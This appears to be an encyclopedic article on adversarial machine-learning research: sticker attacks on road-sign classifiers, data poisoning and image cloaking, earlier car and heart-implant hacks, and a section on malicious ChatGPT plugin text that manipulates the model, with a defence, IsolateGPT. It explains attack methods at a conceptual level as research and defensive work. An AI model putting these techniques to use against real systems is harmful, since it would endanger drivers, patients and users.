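# Physical-world and user-protective adversarial machine learning at Michigan, Chicago and Washington

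## The three groups and the ideas they share

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning systems fail when someone deliberately manipulates their inputs or training data. Its best-known object is the adversarial example, an input altered to make a model get it wrong, often by a change that a person would hardly notice. This change is called a perturbation and is usually written as δ. For some years, most of this work used only digital inputs, such as image files whose pixels a researcher can edit at will. In his 2019 doctoral thesis, *Designing and Evaluating Physical Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Kevin Eykholt still found only a limited number of physical-world studies and considered their methods weak.

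Security researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Washington did much to fill that gap. Between them, they used stickers, sound and laser light to make machine perception fail. A group at the University of Chicago used the same mathematics to build tools that people can use to protect their photographs and artworks from face recognition and image generators.

### The people

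According to his CV, Atul Prakash joined Michigan in 1989 and now chairs its computer science and engineering division. His papers before the road-sign work dealt largely with the security of phone apps and smart-home devices. In its profile *Atul Prakash*, the University of Michigan credits his group with the sticker attack on traffic signs and says the attack inspired GARD, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Kohno, a co-author at Washington, says more modestly that people have cited the paper as part of the motivation for the programme.

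Z. Morley Mao, also a professor at Michigan, works on networks, distributed systems and their security, according to the University of Michigan's *Z. Morley Mao*. Mao and Qi Alfred Chen led the project *Security Analysis of Machine-Learning-Based Sensing in CAV Systems* at Mcity, the university's centre for connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs). The project started because researchers knew that manipulated input could mislead a model, but not how it would affect a vehicle's sensing. Chen, who took his doctorate at Michigan, has taught at the University of California, Irvine, since 2018, according to his 2023 slides, *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems*. Yulong Cao, a former doctoral student of Mao's, is now a research scientist in the autonomous-vehicle group at the chip maker NVIDIA.

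Kevin Fu came to the subject from medical devices. At Michigan he directed a centre for medical device security. He and Kohno both worked on a 2008 study of an implantable defibrillator. Fu moved to Northeastern University in January 2023, according to the university's *New Faculty Spotlight*, and his own page still lists him there. His laboratory works on what USENIX's *Kevin Fu, Northeastern University* calls "analog cybersecurity", which deals with threats that reach a computer through physics.

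Tadayoshi Kohno taught at Washington from 2006 to 2025 and co-directed its Security and Privacy Research Lab. He now holds a chair in computer science, ethics and society at Georgetown University and keeps an affiliate post at Washington. Franziska Roesner remains at Washington as a professor and co-directs the lab. She describes her interest as the security and privacy problems of a technology's users. Ivan Evtimov, who wrote his thesis at Washington and co-wrote the road-sign paper, works at Meta, according to a paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. Eykholt, the road-sign paper's first author and a Michigan graduate, went on to IBM Research. Stony Brook University's *Kevin Eykholt, PHD* describes him as both an attacker and a defender of machine-learning models.

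Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng moved together from the University of California, Santa Barbara, to Chicago in 2017, and they co-direct the SAND (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) Lab there. Zhao studied peer-to-peer networks and online social networks before turning to machine learning security around 2016. Zheng had earlier worked at Bell Labs and Microsoft Research Asia. Their former student Shawn Shan, who led the work on Glaze and Nightshade, is now an assistant professor at Dartmouth. Emily Wenger, another former student, co-led the face-protection tool Fawkes and is now an assistant professor at Duke University.

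Unlike the others, Zhao takes part in the dispute over scraped training data that he studies. He runs a nonprofit that advocates for human creators, advises state legislators in California and Illinois, and serves as a technical expert in class actions against AI companies, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, according to LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao*.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For a grey image, the input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel; a colour image needs three numbers per pixel. The function also contains adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the loss measures how far the output is from the correct label, and the training procedure changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The direction of each step is determined by the gradient, a list that gives, for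 each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little.

An attacker can run the same calculation while holding the weights fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, and a step along it makes the model more wrong about that image. In *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, a lecture for students, Evtimov gives the general rule that if the loss expresses the adversary's goal, following its gradient will produce an image that misleads the network.

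In a toy example, a classifier decides whether an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, shows a stop sign. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. A positive score means "stop sign", and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability. When the image does show a stop sign, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1 − p) times the weights.

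| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Original brightness | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.80 | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Perturbation δ | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Altered brightness | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The original score is 1.20 − 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.40, so the classifier gives a stop sign a probability of 60%. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1 and uses only the sign of each gradient entry, raising the pixel where the entry is positive and lowering it where the entry is negative. The new score is 1.00 − 1.20 + 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.40, which lowers the probability to 40%, raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.91, and flips the label. Only two of the sixteen ways to shift all four pixels up or down by 0.1 push the score below zero, so a random guess would probably have failed.

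A change of 0.1 is still visible, and with four pixels the attacker cannot do much better, but real images have many more pixels. Suppose that an image has 10,000 pixels, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.03, about 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Every change is chosen to lower the score, so together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. The score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.03, a hundredth as much, because its effects mostly cancel out. A perturbation that is tiny at every pixel can therefore have a large effect if someone has chosen its direction.

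Deep networks are not linear, so their gradient is reliable only close to the current image. Attackers therefore often take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Evtimov's lecture uses the standard example from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after faint patterned noise is added, labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

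The toy attack only drove the classifier away from the right answer. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit sign, lowers the loss measured against that label instead. The task then becomes a single minimisation over δ:

minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the original image, f the classifier, y* the label that the attacker wants and J the loss. The term ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Size may be the number of pixels that change (the L0 norm), the sum of the absolute changes (L1) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2). The toy example capped the largest single change. The choice of measure matters because a sticker on a sign changes few pixels but is perfectly visible.

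### What the attacker knows and when the attack happens

The danger of an attack depends on who could carry it out. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states who they are, what they want, and what they know and can do. Roesner (2020), in *Computer Security and Privacy*, teaches beginners to work through the assets that need protection, the possible adversaries, how they might attack, and the resulting risk. An attack that succeeds under one threat model may be impossible under another, so a success rate means little without the threat model.

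The toy attack is white-box because the attacker knew every weight. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals. One way to learn about them is to query the model. If the toy classifier reveals its score, the attacker can raise pixel 1 by 0.01, see the score rise by 0.02 and conclude that the weight is 2. After getting the original image's score, the attacker needs four such trials to recover the whole model, though a photograph would need far more. Some systems return only a final label, so each query reveals less. Prakash and colleagues wrote a 2020 preprint on physical attacks under that restriction.

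Another way is transfer, in which an alteration computed on one model also works on another. Suppose that a second stop-sign classifier has the weights 3, −2, 1 and −1 and subtracts 1.2 from the total. It gives the original image a score of 0.45 and the altered image a score of −0.25, so the same δ works on it, although the attacker never examined it. The perturbation transfers because the two models' corresponding weights have the same signs. Against a model with the weights 2, 3, −1 and −2, the four shifts cancel and the score does not change. Transfer therefore depends on how similar the two models are, and an attacker who relies on it cannot be sure that it will work on a model they have not seen.

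All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data so that the model trained on it behaves wrongly, even on unaltered inputs. For example, suppose a program sorts cats from dogs by a single measurement and draws its boundary halfway between the two averages. The cats in its training set measure 1, 2 and 3 and the dogs 8, 9 and 10, so the boundary is at 5.5. If someone adds three examples that measure 10 but are labeled "cat", the average for cats rises from 2 to 6 and the boundary moves to 7.5. An ordinary dog that measures 7 is then classified as a cat.

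Many attacks on modern systems target the feature extractor, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The rest of the system works from that list. A face recogniser, for instance, can compare the list for a new photograph with the lists for known people and report the nearest match. These attacks replace the target label in the minimisation with a target list, and search for a small δ that brings the features of x + δ close to those of some other image. The system then receives a description of something else, although a person still sees the original picture. Glaze uses this idea. As Claire Fu explains in a University of Chicago article on Shan's work, it makes minimal changes to an artwork that leave it looking the same to people but like a very different style to an AI model.

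### Attackers and defenders change places

The road-sign researchers and the Chicago group solve closely related optimisation problems, but on behalf of different people. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worry about systems in which a wrong answer can be dangerous. The attacker is whoever tampers with the sign, and the victim is the person who relies on the model, such as a passenger in a car that misses a stop sign. The researchers share the model builder's goal, and they attack models so that others can build more resilient ones.

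The Chicago work treats the company that builds a model as the opponent. The company collects images of faces or paintings from the web and trains on them without permission, so the people who appear in the images or made them alter them before the company collects them. Shan told Claire Fu that he hoped Nightshade, which corrupts what an image generator learns, would push companies to stop training on people's work without consent. TEDxChicago's *Dr. Heather Zheng* also presents invisible modifications as a shield against exploitation and a way to rebalance power. In security terms the artist carries out the attack, but the group describes it as self-defense.

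Any method that teaches models to ignore small perturbations makes cars that read road signs safer for passengers, but it can also undo the protection the Chicago group has built for artists. Artists also have less control over timing than someone who tampers with a sign, who faces a model already in service and can try again if the first sticker fails. An artist has to publish first. The company can then choose its model, clean the images or wait for better tools, and the artist cannot recall the copies it holds. She also seldom knows which model it will train, so her protection depends on transfer between models.

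The division does not exactly follow university lines, however. Evtimov's 2021 thesis at Washington was titled *Disrupting Machine Learning: Emerging Threats and Applications for Privacy and Dataset Ownership*. The bibliography dblp records that he also published FoggySight that year with Pascal Sturmfels and Kohno. FoggySight uses adversarial methods to protect people in pictures from facial lookup, and Evtimov and Kohno had both worked earlier on the stop-sign attack.

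## From hacked cars and heart devices to machine learning at Washington

Kohno's group spent almost a decade studying the security of embedded systems, the computers inside everyday products, before it turned to classifiers. Koscher (2014), in *Securing Embedded Systems*, a dissertation that Kohno supervised, writes that these computers are in everything "from cars to microwave ovens" and are increasingly complex and connected to each other and to the internet. The group developed its way of working on two of these products, a heart implant and a family car.

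### Radio commands to a heart implant

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator is a battery-powered device that monitors a patient's heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Clinicians read and adjust the device by radio, using an external unit called a programmer. In 2008 Daniel Halperin, Kohno, Fu and colleagues published *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, which examined whether someone without a programmer could also read and adjust it.

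The team tested an implant that was not in a patient. They recorded the radio traffic between the implant and its programmer, worked out how it encoded data, and found that it was not encrypted. They then replayed recorded commands from a software radio, a general-purpose radio whose signals a computer generates, and the implant carried them out. Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) write in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* that an attacker could obtain the serial number and the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the therapies, or induce fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping effectively. The implant can induce fibrillation so that clinicians can check that it can also end it. The study showed that the implant accepted commands without checking who sent them, but the team demonstrated the attacks only over a few centimetres.

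Defending an implant is difficult because replacing its battery takes surgery. If checking a stranger's message uses power, an attacker can drain the battery by sending messages. Halperin and colleagues proposed "zero-power" defences that run on energy harvested from the incoming radio signal. One makes a sound to warn the patient that someone is communicating with the implant. Another requires the programmer to prove it holds a secret key. A third sends a key through the body as sound, which the patient can notice and a microphone against the skin can pick up.

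Keys create their own danger, because an unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital that does not have the right one. Denning and colleagues addressed this conflict between safety and security with a "cloaker", a device the patient wears. The implant ignores unauthorised programmers while the cloaker is present, and accepts any programmer once emergency staff remove it. But an attacker who jams the cloaker's signal may be able to make the implant behave as though the cloaker were gone.

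### What the internal network of a car allows

Karl Koscher, Kohno, Roesner and colleagues studied the same problem in cars. They worked with Stefan Savage's group at the University of California, San Diego, in a joint centre for automotive security. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), a UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering news release with the same title as their first paper, describes the centre.

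A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run everything from the engine to the windshield wipers. They exchange messages over shared wires, chiefly through a standard called CAN. The 2010 study found that someone who could send messages on these wires could override the engine and the brakes, applying or releasing individual brakes whatever the driver did. The test car had several separate CAN networks. Industry experts later told the researchers that carmakers often separated networks for bandwidth and ease of integration, rather than for security as the researchers had first supposed. Some control units were connected to two networks, so an attacker who took over even the media player could reach the brakes through them.

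Critics objected that an attacker who can plug equipment into a car can also cut its brake lines. In 2011, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, called the criticism justified and investigated whether anyone could hack a car without touching it.

### Routes in from outside

Their threat model separates what the attacker knows from how they can deliver an attack. The team assumed that the attacker has access to a car of the same model and can analyse its software, but cannot break strong encryption by guessing. The attacker could deliver an attack through an intermediary such as a mechanic, by radio within 5 to 300 metres, or from more than a kilometre away. The team found at least one working attack for each kind of access, and every vulnerability they demonstrated gave them complete control over the car's computer systems.

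| Route | What the attacker needs | What the user notices | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update on a CD | Someone to insert the disc | A cryptic message | Small |
| Altered song on a CD | Someone to play it | A CD that malfunctions | Medium |
| Mechanics' diagnostic tool | Access to the service centre's network | Nothing | Can spread from tool to tool |
| Bluetooth through a phone | A malicious app on a phone paired with the car | Nothing | Large |
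| Bluetooth directly | Long periods near the running car | Nothing | Small |
| Cellular call | The means to call the car | Nothing | Large |

In the direct Bluetooth attack, the car accepted pairing requests without any action by the driver, and a laptop could try eight or nine PINs a minute. Three trials took 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours, which would be slow for an attacker targeting one particular car. But if a thousand such cars left a parking garage, the researchers expected to find the PIN of at least one within a minute.

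The cellular attack combined two errors. The car's modem software, from an outside supplier, could handle packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code connecting it to the rest of the unit was written for about 100. A longer message spilled into neighbouring memory (a buffer overflow) and let the caller run their own program. The chosen overflow needed more than 300 bytes, which took about 14 seconds to send at 21 bytes a second, but the car ended calls after 12 seconds if the caller had not proved their identity. The second error let the attacker pass this identity check, because the car accepted a wrong answer in a particular format for about one in 256 of its random challenges. Checkoway and colleagues put the average number of calls needed at 128, although independent random challenges would make it 256.

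They also asked what a criminal would gain. They used a single command to make two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime. They recorded conversations in a car's cabin and sent them over the internet. They also had the car unlock its doors, start its engine and bypass its anti-theft system, so that an accomplice could drive it forward and backward. They stopped there because they did not want to break the steering lock. They considered theft and eavesdropping plausible motives, and terrorism or "cyber war" highly speculative. At the time, nobody knew of a real attack of this kind.

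Virtually all the flaws lay where code from one organisation met code from another. The modem software was sound, for example, but the programmers who connected it to the car had not understood its assumptions. Carmakers bought software as they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and receiving a finished component, and they often had no access to the source code. Savage later said in Fortune's *Security experts hack cars* (2016) that code from so many vendors can make it virtually impossible for a manufacturer to know all the software in its cars.

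Checkoway and colleagues recommended that carmakers, among other things, refuse Bluetooth pairing unless the driver starts it, have the car dial out instead of accepting data from callers, and check the length of incoming messages. They admitted that none of this was new, but carmakers had not previously faced adversaries who could reach a car from a distance.

### Disclosure and a five-year repair

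The papers did not name the car. According to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw*, it was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, and the researchers told General Motors (GM) and the US road-safety regulator in 2010. They also prepared an early version of the second paper for a National Academy of Sciences committee on electronic vehicle controls and unintended acceleration, according to the *FAQ* of CAESS, the joint centre.

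GM first updated the software in later models and tried to block calls from unauthorised numbers, but the researchers could still reach vulnerable cars, according to Bitdefender's *Millions of General Motors cars were vulnerable to hackers*. GM eventually fixed the older units with an update over the cellular network. Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* dates the complete fix to late 2014, while Bitdefender's article, which relies on an interview with GM's head of product cybersecurity, dates the update to 2015.

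By then other researchers had chosen to publicize their work. In 2015 two of them took control of a Jeep in St. Louis from a laptop in Pittsburgh, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. UC San Diego's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* (2015) reports, citing the Associated Press, that this was the first recall to correct a cybersecurity problem. The contrast with GM, whose customers drove vulnerable cars for years without knowing it, gives some support to the view that private disclosure lets companies delay. UW Allen School News' *UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack 'far ahead of its time'* (2015), drawing on an article in Wired, attributes GM's delay more to an unprepared industry than to negligence. The university has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, because GM struggled to fix the flaw even when it tried. The two cases also do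 not isolate the effect of going public, because carmakers had had five years of warning by the time of the Jeep attack.

UC San Diego credits the car studies with leading, over the longer term, to new automotive security standards and organisations, more government attention to vehicle security, and much follow-on research. This is again a university's account of its own work, though the recall shows that by 2015 the industry treated software flaws as safety defects.

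### What carried over to classifiers

The car studies followed a method that other researchers could reuse. The team tested a mass-produced car, one of 100,000 to 200,000 of its model built that year, and used two equivalent vehicles to check that the results did not depend on one of them. They also bought spare control units because failed attempts to insert code often ruined the originals. They wrote down what the attacker could know and do, then traced each attack from the first message to its effect on the car. Before publishing, they told the people who could repair the flaw. Testing the whole product mattered because parts that each worked as specified could be unsafe in combination.

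Evtimov and Kohno brought this approach to the road-sign attack together with Earlence Fernandes, who had come to Washington after a doctorate with Prakash at Michigan. The insistence on physical conditions carried over directly. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign cannot edit the image inside the car's camera, so the sticker has to work as the car's distance and angle change. The whole-product test did not carry over at first, since the researchers attacked classifiers that they had trained themselves. The change of target also raised a legal puzzle, which Fernandes, Evtimov, Kohno and legal scholars took up in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*

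Learned models differ from car software most in how they can be repaired. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by adding a length check, and normal messages will still get through. A classifier's mistakes come from the combined effect of weights that also produce its correct answers. Its code works as its designers intended, so there is no faulty line to correct.

The four-pixel stop-sign classifier described earlier illustrates the difficulty. It gave the original sign a score of 0.40 and the altered sign a score of −0.40, and any score above zero meant "stop sign". Its owner could try adding 0.5 to every score, so that the altered sign would score 0.10 and get the right label. But every image of something else that used to score between −0.5 and zero would now be labeled a stop sign too. The attacker could also change each pixel by 0.12 instead of 0.10, which would lower the original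 sign's new score from 0.90 to −0.06 and cause the classifier to mislabel it again.

Real model builders have better options, such as retraining on altered examples with the correct labels. This can make attacks harder but doesn't guarantee protection against alterations that differ from those in training. It may also change the model's answers on ordinary images, so the builder has to test the whole model again. Disclosure is also harder without a complete fix. GM could eventually send its cars an update that closed a known hole, but a weakness that transfers between models may affect many companies at once, and none of them has a complete fix to install.

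### Adversarial shortcuts

In 2021, the year of FoggySight, Evtimov and Kohno also used this weakness to help people who publish data. Their paper with Ian Covert and Aditya Kusupati, *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, is a proof of concept for image classification. The owner of a dataset adds signals to the images before releasing them, so that people can still use them but a model trained on them performs badly on unaltered images.

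The technique works because training reinforces a model's use of any pattern that predicts the label. Suppose a dataset has ten kinds of animal and its owner adds a different faint pattern to each kind. The pattern identifies the animal every time, while ears, fur and posture are harder to learn and sometimes misleading. A model can therefore reach a very low training loss by relying on this shortcut and learning little about animals. On new photographs without the patterns, it may do hardly better than a random guess, which would be right 10% of the time. In the researchers' experiments, the technique kept models from reaching high accuracy on unmodified images.

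Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) gives the example of image models that fail to recognise cows when the grass behind them is removed. The paper examined several poisoning methods meant to make a trained model useless in general, and found that even simple linear models could easily fit the perturbations these methods produced. To test whether this property explained the attacks' success, the paper used synthetic perturbations that were too faint to see but that a linear model could separate by class. Deep networks were very vulnerable to them. This is good evidence that the property explains the attacks' success, because the synthetic perturbations contained nothing else useful for the networks to learn.

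This protection is fragile, partly because the patterns have to match the labels. That is easy for an organisation that releases an entire labelled dataset but much harder for one person who posts a few photographs. A company with enough clean images of the same classes can also learn from those instead, or it can process the protected images to try to weaken the signal. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective methods, treats whether the signal survives such countermeasures as the main question for explicit shortcuts. It describes newer designs that anticipate image restoration or place the signal in particular spatial frequencies so that filtering is less likely to remove it. Even with these designs, the publisher has to choose a signal before knowing what the trainer will do. Researchers have also extended shortcuts from classification to tasks in which a model has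 to locate regions or contours.

### Language models connected to outside software

The group's work on language models follows the car studies more closely. In 2023 Umar Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner published *LLM Platform Security*, an evaluation of the plugins that OpenAI then offered for ChatGPT. A plugin connected the chatbot to an outside service, such as a shop or a travel site. Its developer described what it could do in ordinary language, and the platform put that description into the model's input so that the model could determine when to use the plugin.

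Outside developers therefore supplied components for the platform, much as suppliers did for GM. The connection between these components and the platform was even less precise than in the car. A program can check whether a packet exceeds 100 bytes, but it has no equally exact test for whether a sentence describes a service or manipulates the model that processes it. A plugin's text could affect how the model handled the user's other requests, including those meant for a different plugin.

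Iqbal and colleagues considered how users, plugins and the platform could each use their abilities against the others. They then looked for real plugins that illustrated these attacks, and revised their list of attacks as they went. Some plugins showed the potential for such problems, including ones that asked users for credentials to their own computers. This does not mean that the developers were malicious or that anyone was harmed. The study identified risks in an actual product but, unlike the car experiments, did not develop a working attack for every risk.

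The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publication. By their account, the company replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform, and asked them to report problems with the model itself, such as ignored instructions, through a separate channel. The researchers disagreed with OpenAI about the risk. The exchange shows that the disclosure process that had worked for car software is an awkward fit for learned behaviour, because a company first has to accept that an undesirable response is a security flaw. OpenAI has since retired these plugins, but AI agents that call outside tools face the same problem.

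Several of the same researchers later built a defence called *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2025). It runs each connected app in a separate environment, and a central component controls what the apps may exchange. This stops an app from reading everything in the user's session or quietly redirecting another app. In the researchers' tests, *IsolateGPT* prevented many attacks that worked on a system without isolation, and it kept the same functions available. It added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of the queries. A model can still misunderstand a hostile instruction, but isolation limits what the mistake can affect. In 2011 the group had made a similar recommendation to carmakers, that a control unit with access to several networks should accept new software only from the least exposed one.

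## Stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign

Researchers at Michigan, Washington, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere developed the road-sign attack together. Eykholt and colleagues first released the work in July 2017 and presented the final version in 2018 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), computes a pattern that someone can print, cut out and stick on a stop sign so that a classifier labels it as a speed limit sign. The attacker changes only an object that the car's camera will film, whereas earlier car-hacking studies had looked for ways into the car's computers.

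### Four physical obstacles

Sticker attacks are difficult mainly because the camera moves. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the image, the viewing angle changes, and the light may change too, so a pattern computed for one photograph can fail in the next. The attacker also can't control the background behind the sign, whereas digital attacks usually alter the whole image.

The changes to the sign cannot be too faint, or the camera's sensor will not register them. Printers also cannot reproduce some of the colours on a screen, and they print others slightly differently.

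### The objective, term by term

RP2 starts from the minimisation introduced earlier, λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*), which is used to search for a small perturbation δ that makes the classifier assign the image x the attacker's chosen label y*. Eykholt and colleagues changed it to deal with each obstacle.

To handle changing views, the researchers replaced the single image x with many images x_i of the sign and minimised the average loss, E[J]. Some were photographs of real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They produced others in software by cropping at random, changing the brightness and distorting the shape. They included real photographs because simulation can miss physical effects.

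Averaging the loss over several views can favour a sticker that works moderately well in all of them over one that works very well in only one. Suppose that sticker A gives the label "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 98% in one view but only 10% in two others, while sticker B gives it 60% in all three. The loss is −ln p, where p is the label's probability, so A's average loss is (0.02 + 2.30 + 2.30)/3 = 1.54 and B's is 0.51. Minimising the average loss therefore selects B.

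The same sticker looks different in each photograph, so the alignment function T_i applies the sign's transformation in image i to the perturbation. If the sign is tilted by 20 degrees, T_i tilts the sticker by 20 degrees too.

A mask M keeps the perturbation on the sign. It is a grid the size of the image, with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M pixel by pixel removes any change to the background. The researchers shaped the mask like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on road signs and tend to ignore, so the stickers can be bold enough for a camera to register.

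The last addition is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, the non-printability score (NPS). Eykholt and colleagues took it from Sharif and colleagues, who had printed patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. The score multiplies together each colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the pattern. If a printer could produce only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 would score zero because one of its distances is zero. A grey of 0.7 would score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024.

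Together, these changes give the full objective:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*)]

A larger λ makes the pattern fainter but the attack somewhat less successful. The researchers raised it for one test on a right-turn sign because they wanted a subtle change.

### Finding where the stickers should go

Early experiments showed that the position of the mask affected how well the attack worked. The researchers suspected that some regions of a sign were weaker against attack than others. To find the weak regions, they first ran the minimisation with a mask that covered the entire sign. They measured the perturbation by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because it favours solutions that leave most pixels unchanged.

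Minimizing the L1 norm concentrates the perturbation on the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. Suppose that changing pixel A by one unit lowers the loss by 3, changing pixel B by one unit lowers it by 1, and the attacker needs a drop of 3. Changing A alone by 1 achieves this with an L1 norm of 1. Changing A by 0.9 and B by 0.3 achieves the same drop, but with an L1 norm of 1.2. Under the L2 norm, the straight-line distance, the spread-out change is smaller, at about 0.95 compared with 1 for changing A alone.

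The researchers drew a mask over the sensitive regions in the resulting picture, then ran the minimisation again with the L2 norm to compute the final stickers. This stage was only partly automatic because a person chose the shapes.

### Lab and drive-by tests

Eykholt and colleagues trained two road-sign classifiers as targets for their attacks. LISA-CNN distinguished the 17 most common signs in LISA, a dataset of US road signs, and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German dataset, reached 95.7%. The team had no German stop signs for the physical experiments, so they replaced the stop signs in the German dataset with American ones.

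In the lab test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's label and had labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. The second condition keeps the classifier's mistakes on unaltered signs out of the success rate.

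For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and began recording about 250 feet from the sign. They drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame, because a self-driving car would probably not have time to process every frame. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

The team tried both stickers and full-size posters that covered the sign. One set of stickers looked like graffiti of the words "LOVE" and "HATE", and another was made up of black and white blocks that could pass for abstract art.

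| Alteration | Classifier | Label sought | Lab positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | – |
| Art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

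Each of the 15 positions accounts for 6.7 percentage points of a lab success rate, so small differences between the rates mean little. The results at individual positions are more informative. The graffiti stickers failed at five positions, all at 5 or 10 feet, and worked at every position from 15 feet outwards. The art stickers fooled LISA-CNN at all 15 positions, but sometimes only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

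GTSRB-CNN was more erratic. From 15 feet straight ahead, it classified the altered sign as a Speed Limit 80 sign with 98% confidence, but from the same distance at 15 degrees, it classified it as a stop sign with 90% confidence. Averaging over many views makes the attack likely to succeed across the range but doesn't guarantee success at any one point. If a car took a vote over many frames, success in more than 80% of them would still produce the wrong answer.

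The researchers also attacked Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier that others had trained. One sticker made it label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten positions. Another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in ten of fourteen positions, and the label was wrong in all fourteen. These tests covered shorter distances, but they show that the method is not limited to the small sign classifiers the team had built.

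### What the researchers controlled

All of these were white-box attacks. Eykholt and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that a determined attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by probing it, and that defenders should prepare for the strongest opponent. Both reasons are reasonable, but the team left open whether RP2 would work as a black-box attack.

The researchers also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it, so that the altered signs lined up with the images used to compute the stickers. No one does this for a moving car, so the success rates may not carry over to one. When the researchers later cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the art stickers produced the chosen label in only 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, which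 is also dangerous for a stop sign. Careful cropping therefore accounted for part of the attack's success, especially at producing the chosen label.

Some press coverage ignored these conditions. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* stated that the team had "tricked self-driving cars", although the only car in the experiment was one with a phone attached. The researchers themselves acknowledged in an online FAQ, quoted by UC San Diego, that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable, and they presented the work as a warning about future designs. Tech Policy Lab's *Robust physical world attacks on machine learning modules* pointed out that cars may also carry other sensors, such as lidar.

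An RP2 attacker has to alter each sign, and anyone who inspects the sign can see the stickers. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) avoids both problems by putting a dotted sticker on the camera, but the attacker then needs access to the camera. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) puts the stickers in the same place on every street sign, so the attacker does not need a separate design for each type of sign.

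### Do moving cars need to worry?

A self-driving car's camera records whole scenes rather than cropped pictures of signs, so the car needs an object detector, a model that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each one and labels it. Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth at the University of Illinois argued that this difference, together with the car's motion, made the threat much smaller.

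Lu, Sibai and colleagues started the dispute with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), shortly before the first version of RP2 appeared. They applied three existing digital attacks to photographs of stop signs, printed the results on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. In the photographs taken at 0.5 metres, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular fast detector, found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27% respectively, so the attack had almost no effect.

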